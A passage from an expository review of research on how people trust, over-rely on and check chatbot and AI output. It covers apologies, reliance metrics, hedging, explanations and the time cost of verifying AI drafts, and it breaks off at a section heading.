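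The study measured which apology people liked, not whether an apology made them trust or use the chatbot again. No participant saw a correction without an apology, which might have worked just as well. People who chose the bare apology mostly did so because it was short.

A person who apologises usually means to do better next time, but a chatbot can apologise whether or not anything about it will change. Evidence of a correction should therefore count for more than a chatbot's apology. Sun and Cryder, in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, found that people give machines credit for correcting their errors.

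In their first study, 302 people read a scenario and chose between an algorithm and a human. When neither had made a mistake, 28% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had made a mistake and corrected it, 33% chose it, which was not a significant difference. But when the human had made and corrected the same mistake, 56% chose the algorithm, so the human lost more trust than the algorithm. Perhaps people think a corrected mistake is less likely to recur in a program than in a person. Every mistake in this study was corrected, so we can't tell from it how much the correction helped.

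In a later study by Sun and Cryder, 476 people predicted the incomes of ten US residents for a bonus. Participants who saw both themselves and an algorithm make errors became less willing to use the algorithm, but willingness recovered when both could learn from their errors. Berger and colleagues similarly found that people did not penalise an algorithm more than a human if the algorithm could learn.

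However, users may misjudge what a chatbot has learned. It can take a correction into account for the rest of a conversation without any change to the underlying model, so the same mistake may come back in the next conversation, when the user has stopped looking for it.

### When restoring trust is the wrong aim

Regaining trust helps users only if the model is trustworthy. Players in the betting game would have earned more if they had trusted the system more, because its stated confidence had become a good guide again. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had learned to ignore an assistant that was always wrong would have done worse if an apology had persuaded them to trust it again.

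Some methods raise trust whether or not a system has improved. In early research by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an automated aid might err made students rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends with good ones. If late errors affect people's judgments most, this would make the system seem more reliable without making it more accurate.

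To find out whether a repair has helped, researchers would need to count how many more right answers and how many more wrong answers people follow afterwards. A rise in trust ratings doesn't show which has increased. After some errors, the best response is to keep distrusting the model at one task while using it for others. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked for comments on the invented citation, about 15% of the responses mentioned changing how the person would use the chatbot, and about 20% made future trust conditional on its performance.

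## Whether reliance can be made to match reliability

Designers have tried to get people to follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They have added statements of uncertainty, explanations, sources or warnings to the model's output, or let people edit it. A fair evaluation of these methods has to count the correct answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they avoid.

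### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed scoring people with two rates. People answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers leave out every case where the advice matched the first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

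relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low score on relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applied the rates to 46 doctors, who answered cases first alone and then with an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, so when the LLM wrongly contradicted a doctor who had been right, the doctor's final answer was wrong about a third of the time. Helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, partly because the LLM had many more chances to correct a doctor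 than to mislead one. Neither rate depends on the number of chances, so the two rates alone can't show how much the advice helped.

### When a perfect user seems to over-rely

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues compare a person's score with the best score possible with the same information. This lets them separately measure the two losses mentioned earlier, one from following the AI too much or too little and the other from following it on the wrong questions.

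Suppose a user and a model disagree on 100 questions with two options, so that exactly one of them is right each time. On 80 ordinary questions, the model is right 70 times. The other 20 questions involve counting objects in a photograph, and the model is right on only 5 of them. The user can see which questions involve counting but has no other clue about who is right. The best policy is to follow the model on the ordinary questions and keep their own answers on the counting ones, which gives 70 + 15 = 85 right answers. The table compares this policy with two others.

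| | Follows on ordinary questions only | Follows 80% of the time, at random | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Right answers | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Lost by following too much or too little | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lost by following on the wrong questions | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Even the ideal user has a relative self-reliance of only 60%, which looks like over-reliance although they had no way to tell which ordinary questions the model would get wrong. The random follower's 20% also looks like too much trust, but this person follows the model exactly as often as the ideal user. If they followed it less often, still at random, they would score even lower on the task. They need to learn to doubt the model on counting questions instead.

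To separate the two losses, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does:

reliance loss = best possible score − best score possible at the person's rate of following

discrimination loss = best score possible at that rate − the person's actual score

They then divide both by the most people could gain from using their clues instead of always or never following the AI. In the example, this maximum gain is 85 − 75 = 10, so the random follower's discrimination loss is 20/10 = 2.

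Schemmer and colleagues recognized that some errors can't be detected. They point out that if errors are random, people should follow whichever is better on average, their own judgment or the AI's. They designed their rates for tasks where some errors follow a pattern, but researchers seldom know how much of the pattern a participant could have seen.

The choice of score can change the conclusions researchers draw from an experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on logic questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

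This method's ideal can be too demanding. If every question in an experiment is different, calculating the ideal from the results in effect gives the ideal user the answers, which exaggerates how badly real people discriminate. Guo and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound, and they reached the same conclusions after grouping similar questions. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers still don't agree on which measure of appropriate reliance to use. Most of the experiments below report measures close to Schemmer and colleagues' two rates.

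### Answers that admit doubt

The simplest remedy is for the model to say when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some people worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

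First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, an increase over 63.9% that could be due to chance. The table shows the researchers' estimates, from an exploratory analysis, of how often people answered correctly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
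| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges reduced over-reliance, but they also led people to reject some right answers. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is over two fifths. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a model that is right 95% of the time would not help its users by hedging at random.

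Random hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves on 34% of questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a similar pattern in a pilot study, though with only six people. Random hedges would presumably help less when people can't look anything up.

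Hedges should help more if the model uses them when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in experiments with 301 people (summarised in UC Irvine, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that an LLM's answers to exam-style questions were right. With the model's usual wording, they consistently overestimated its accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

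This is better evidence of discrimination than Kim and colleagues' experiment provides, but it measures what people believed rather than whether they acted on the answers. It also depends on the model's confidence being a usable guide to its accuracy, because errors made with high confidence won't come with a hedge.

Hedging may also hurt the company that sells the model. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges). Impersonal hedges did not cause this drop, but they improved accuracy less.

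### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones by exposing bad reasoning, but it could also make every answer more persuasive. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people who received AI advice with explanations and those who received it without.

An average effect near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people adopted correct advice more often when explanations gave examples than when they pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The estimate of this drop is imprecise, ranging from 1 to 25%.

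The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which tested a newer multimodal model, GPT-5.1, supports the same conclusion. Adding written explanations to the model's advice increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how finely the model broke down its advice. The share rose because people followed more of both the good and the bad advice, not because they judged it better. They overruled bad advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With a worse model, the same explanations might have lowered the share of appropriate decisions.

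The kind of explanation may matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight hard maths and science problems, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. One group saw only the answers, and four other groups also saw explanations.

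| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures are less clear than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people discriminate. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it did help people discriminate. It also produced the same overall accuracy as arguments on both sides (60.4%, against 53.8% with the answer alone). Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. Each group had just 25 people,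 so differences of a few points are weak evidence either way. Arguments on both sides are still promising, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

A model's reasoning can also help people notice that its answer is wrong. When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and their verdicts were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their verdicts were right 67% of the time. Confused reasoning may have warned them of a wrong answer, although some may have rated the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

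A larger experiment also suggests that visible flaws reduce over-reliance. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, both right and wrong. People over-relied less when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation of a wrong answer was inconsistent. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions more easily than missing steps. But designers can't count on wrong answers to have inconsistent explanations, and a model that writes more consistently will give readers fewer such clues.

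Unlike explanations, sources let people check an answer against something the model didn't write. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence. Sources also help only people who open them. In the medical study, people clicked on links far less often than they said they had based their answers on their own reading of the linked sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it.

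### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

Some designs are meant to slow people down rather than give them more information. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

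One group saw the plain advice, and a second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability. The last group saw an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to work it out themselves. The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and resisted advice that would not. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

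| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: resisted bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Jars: followed good advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars: resisted bad advice | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43% |

Withholding the answer reduced over-reliance on both tasks. On the jar task, it also made people reject much more good advice, perhaps because some didn't think the calculation was worth doing. Highlighting had a similar drawback on the logic questions, although the drop in how often people followed good advice could be due to chance. Part of the problem may be that a model's uncertainty about the next word doesn't always mean its claim is uncertain, so the highlighted words weren't necessarily the doubtful facts.

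Whether such trade-offs are worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. When half the advice on the logic questions was good, people who saw highlighting made the right choice 57% of the time, slightly more than the 55% for plain advice. If four fifths of the advice had been good and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 54% of the time with highlighting and 62% with plain advice. An experiment with an unreliable model could therefore miss the harm a design would do with a reliable one.

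Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. Only the reminder significantly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions, where it rose from 1.17 to 1.62. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. However, they compared this ratio with the plain version 12 times, counting three ways of defining reliance on the jars, and did not correct for the number of tests, so one such result isn't surprising. None of the designs significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

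Across all the groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. A design that asks people to check whenever they feel unsure would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

The reminder was the same on every answer, so it couldn't help people tell which answers to doubt. Like the random hedges in the medical study, it could help only by making people think harder or check other sources. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with frequent false alarms. Their experiment typically took under ten minutes, so it can't show how soon that would happen. Kim and colleagues also caution that people who use a system repeatedly may respond differently from people in a single session.

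### Letting people change the output

Most of these remedies aim to stop people following bad advice, but *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) addresses people's reluctance to follow good advice. In three studies with money at stake, people were considerably more willing to use a good forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference, so people seemed to want some control over the result but not necessarily very much.

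Participants who could adjust the forecasts also performed better, mainly because they relied more on a good algorithm. The result doesn't show that they knew which forecasts needed changing. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the option to adjust reduced reliance loss. The same option could do harm if the algorithm were worse than its users, because they might become just as willing to use it.

Limits on adjustment work well for numbers. If people can change a forecast by at most five points, they can make it at most five points worse, though they also can't fully correct one that is 30 points off. Drafts and code have no comparable limit. A small edit won't fix a prescription record that contains an invented medicine, because somebody has to notice the entry and remove it. Most people can already edit what a chatbot writes, so letting them edit the output may help less with multimodal models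 than it did with fixed formulas.

### Warmth and the habit of checking

A chatbot's manner can affect reliance even when its answers stay the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Everyone got the same answers, but some people got them in a neutral tone and others with emojis, emotional language and an opening "Amazing question!" People could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

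The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues see this as a hidden cause of over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. A neutral style might then reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more right answers. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy or on whether people checked the chatbot's answers.

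Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited a non-AI website on every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but the researchers measured trust after the task, which could already have changed it.

This makes it harder to design one remedy for everyone. People who never open another page gain little from a list of sources, while those who check everything don't need a reminder to check and may already be rejecting good answers. Some habitual checkers in this study wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The websites may have been less useful because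 the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict.

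## What unreliable output costs in time and quality

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who looked up every answer elsewhere spent extra time because the chatbot was unreliable, while people who looked up nothing risked getting answers wrong. Measuring the harm from unreliable output means counting both the extra time and the wrong answers. Studies of developers and consultants often report time and quality, but not how harmful an extra error would have to be before the AI stopped being worth using.

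### Time saved and escaped errors

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares two complete ways of doing a job, one with AI and one without. The clock runs from the moment a worker receives the task until they hand over the result. An auditor who doesn't know which results involved AI then looks for escaped errors, meaning errors still present in the finished work. This gives two numbers:

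time saved = 1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI)

excess escaped errors = share of results with an error, with AI − share of results with an error, without AI

The second number is a difference because people working alone also make mistakes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which readers judged that something was missing in 18.5% of their assessments of AI chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports. A hospital that counted only the AI's omissions would attribute the full 18.5% to using AI, although the rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than the radiologists'.

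Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. The second analyst saved 28 more minutes, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

If AI saves time but lets more errors through, its value depends on what an escaped error costs. Suppose each one costs c minutes to put right. The net saving per task is then the minutes saved minus c times the excess escaped errors, which is zero when

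c = minutes saved per task / excess escaped errors per task

The break-even value of an error is the time AI saves divided by the number of errors it adds. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through 3 more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes over those tasks, or 600 minutes per added error. Using it is then worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes. If AI slows the work but prevents errors, it is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than losing the time it takes to prevent one. Lijo deliberately doesn't set a value for the harm an error does, since a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. Some harms, such as a patient taking the wrong dose, are hard to express in minutes.

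In one study, AI assistance made work faster without making it less accurate. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, studied researchers extracting data from medical studies for six systematic reviews. Either Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, or people did the whole job. According to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, 9.0% of the extractions were wrong with AI and 11.0% without it. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%), and the median time saved was 41 minutes per study. The time figure is less certain because Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

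Small studies can miss errors that users fail to catch. In the randomized trial *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people took an average of 27.5 minutes with an LLM and 34.5 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine results with the LLM and all eleven without it were correct. But someone who gets one result in five wrong would still get nine right in a row about one time in seven, so the trial is weak evidence on whether the LLM added errors.

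### How long a draft is worth checking

To work out how long people should check an AI's draft, Lijo uses a formula from research on searching for targets that B. O. Koopman did for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, and finding it takes k minutes on average, then

chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, a person finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. In each further 5 minutes, they find 63% of the remaining errors, so they find fewer each time.

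Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error, that correcting an error takes R minutes and that an escaped one costs c minutes. After V minutes of fruitless and fruitful checks alike, the average chance that a draft still contains an undetected error is q × exp(−V/k). One more minute finds that error about one time in k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The minute is therefore worth spending as long as

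q × exp(−V/k) × (c − R) / k > 1

So a worker who knows the error rate should check until the remaining risk falls to

stopping level = k / (c − R)

which takes

V = k × ln(q / stopping level)

If q is already below the stopping level, checking is a net loss. Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the stopping level at 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Escaped errors |
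|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

An AI that errs on 2% of drafts instead of 30% makes this worker much faster, but the finished work has no fewer errors. The worker stops checking when the remaining risk of an error no longer justifies another minute. That level of risk depends on k, R and c, not on the AI, so a better AI only shortens the checking needed to reach it. Quality improves once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, because the worker then doesn't check at all and the finished work has the same error rate as the AI's drafts.

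Above that level, making errors easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer does. If links to sources halved the time it took to find an error, the rate of escaped errors would also halve, to 0.42%.

A worker can't observe the AI's error rate directly, however, and has to estimate it from checked drafts. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 checked drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of task in those drafts.

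### Trusting too much and too little

The table below applies the same numbers to three workers whose AI is wrong 10% of the time. Each worker checks the output for as long as would make sense if their belief about the error rate were correct. Times are averages in minutes per task.

| Believed error rate | Checking and correcting | Escaped errors | Later cost of escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
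| 1% | 1 | 8.5% | 51 | 52 |
| 10% | 13 | 0.85% | 5 | 18 |
| 100% | 25 | 0.08% | Under 1 | 25 |

The overconfident worker seems to be the most productive, finishing 12 minutes sooner than the calibrated one. Once the escaped errors are included, that worker loses about 33 minutes a task, compared with only 7 for the worker who expects every draft to be wrong. If a worker underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, the loss is

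loss = k × (m − 1 − ln m)

With m = 10 this is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3) = 33.5 minutes, and with m = 1/10 it is 5 × (0.1 − 1 + 2.3) = 7 minutes. The two differ because escaped errors grow in proportion to m, while checking time changes only with the logarithm of m. Overconfident workers skip the early minutes of checking, when they would find the most errors, while suspicious workers add late minutes, when they find few. The formula holds only if the worker does some checking, because the loss is already at its maximum for someone who trusts the AI too much to check at all.

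Lijo tested the prediction about overconfidence on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines it could check and passed 22.5% of the briefs with a wrong figure. According to the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer was given these values, whereas people usually have only a vague idea of the consequences of an error.

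### Which results depend on the assumptions

The calculation assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the search formula holds and that a corrected draft is sound. It also assumes that the worker wants to minimise the total time everyone spends, including time other people lose to an error, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check and uses all of that time.

The constant 0.85% rate is the least robust result. Lijo calculates that if workers stop as soon as they find an error, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so a better AI makes the finished work slightly worse. The rate also varies if the search formula is wrong, for example because errors become harder to find the longer one looks. And if a worker can check every line, as the AI reviewer could with nine lookups, a full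 check may leave no errors. The prediction about overconfidence is more robust, because Lijo proves that trusting the AI more never makes the work slower or lets fewer errors through, however the chance of finding an error grows with time.

People may also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of their targets when targets were less common. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of cases contained one. If a better AI doubled the time needed to find each remaining error, the stopping level in the example would rise from 0.85% to 1.7%, and more errors would escape.

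Many workers also don't bear the full consequences of their mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model to show that this can make even a perfectly rational worker less valuable to an employer. In Lijo's example, suppose the company loses 600 minutes to an escaped error but the worker loses only 60. The worker's stopping level is then 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, so they won't check an AI that is wrong 9% of the time, though the company would want them to spend about 12 minutes on each draft. Telling them the AI's true error rate wouldn't help, because they already know it.

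Finally, the calculation treats every draft as equally likely to be wrong, but an AI that flags its doubtful answers can save people a lot of checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Yet to reach a reliability of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The audits included each system's stated confidence, so Sonnet 5's confidence was probably a better guide to which cases people needed to review.

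### How much people actually check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestions against the benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed route. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

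In the first study, people who saw only the AI's answer followed its mistakes more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve without help. In the second study, people who had to trace the route themselves from a list of directions ("left, up, right") followed more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted. In a third study, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

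In the fourth study, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they over-relied less when the reward was higher. In the last study, people could earn more credits by going without the explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of a possible 100, to keep a highlighted route than to keep written directions.

These results fit Lijo's calculation well. People let fewer errors through when the errors were easier to find or when they had more to lose by missing them. This may also be why explanations have so little effect on average in other experiments. People have no reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task. But the mazes were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, unlike a wrong paragraph about tax law.

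Higher stakes may not help when people don't know what to look for. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from images of block creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the possible bonus was £4.50, but earning it required higher accuracy. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, yet over-relied on it more. This is surprising because simply following the AI would have given them 70% accuracy, too low to earn any of the larger bonus. Johnson suggests that they couldn't confirm their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. In Lijo's terms, k was probably very large for them, so extra time helped little.

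Other experiments with payments also give mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paying raters for accuracy neither significantly improved their accuracy nor reduced over-reliance, and it shrank the benefit they got from AI assistance. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people could earn a bonus for solving certain tasks themselves, and they relied on the AI for 10% of those tasks and 45% of the others. But some people chose to solve a task themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, so the bonus sometimes paid for work they only appeared to do.

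The reasons people give for checking AI output, or not checking it, are much the same as the factors in the formula. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Those who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they knew less about the subject or when the answer seemed illogical.

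Checking a fluent AI's answers only when they look wrong is risky, as Kelley and colleagues point out, because the errors that are hardest to detect never prompt a check. People also may not learn from the errors they miss. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were still overconfident in the second round after seeing how they had done in the first.

Making checking easier doesn't guarantee better checking either. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the relevant facts cut the time students spent checking LLM answers by nearly 25%. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with an LLM's explanation were faster than those who read retrieved sources, partly because they missed errors. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help.

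In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to the summary by epocrates, they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 80% of them agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Their workload may have fallen partly because they checked too little.

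Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations of such systems, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Omissions were particularly hard to find, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

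### Good output left unused

Lijo's formula makes the harm from excessive suspicion look small because even the most suspicious worker in it still uses the draft. After a bad error, a real person may stop using the AI and lose everything it would have contributed.

An invented example shows how large that loss can be. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to request and receive a draft from the AI that is wrong on 10% of drafts. With ideal checking, a task takes about 23 minutes, including time lost later to errors the checking missed. A person working by hand needs 30 minutes and makes an error 1% of the time, which adds 6 minutes on average, so the AI saves about 13 minutes a task. A worker who weighed these times correctly would give up the AI only if they thought it was wrong more than half the time. If the work took 20 minutes by hand before counting errors, the AI would save less than 3 minutes,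 and the worker would give it up if they thought it was wrong about 15% of the time.

On this reasoning, a moderately excessive error penalty does little harm, because it only stops people from using an AI that barely helps them. But people don't always reason this way. Many participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues bet against a forecasting model that they rated as more accurate. A small loss of trust can also have a large effect on use. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of handing tasks to an AI rises or falls in proportion to the share handed over, so the best choice is normally to hand over everything or nothing. A slight change in the AI's ability can switch a worker between the two, and a slight change in the worker's opinion of it presumably can too.

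In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people earned less because they kept betting cautiously after the system had become reliable again. In Johnson's experiment, when people first made a wrong diagnosis and the AI then offered the right one, they typically did not adopt it in over a third of cases. The same people often followed the AI's wrong advice, so making them trust it more would have led them to accept more of its wrong diagnoses as well as more of its correct ones.

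Outside experiments, low use doesn't prove that people are too suspicious. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and almost always edited them before sending. The drafts didn't consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Clinicians who ignore such drafts may be losing nothing, but to find out, researchers would need to know how long the ignored drafts would have taken to correct and how many errors the clinicians made without them.

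## Why estimates of the cost disagree

Published estimates of how AI affects people's work differ widely, sometimes even in sign. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers finished a small exercise in 56% less time with an AI assistant. Two years later, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI in a trial of their everyday work. A single test can also produce very different figures, as Lijo points out. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of professional tasks, it said that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. In its paper on the test, OpenAI reported a speed gain for GPT-5 of 1.12 to 1.39 times, once an expert had reviewed the output and redone whatever failed. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between tasks, people and models, but much of it comes from how researchers measure and summarise the results.

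### Gains and losses that cancel out

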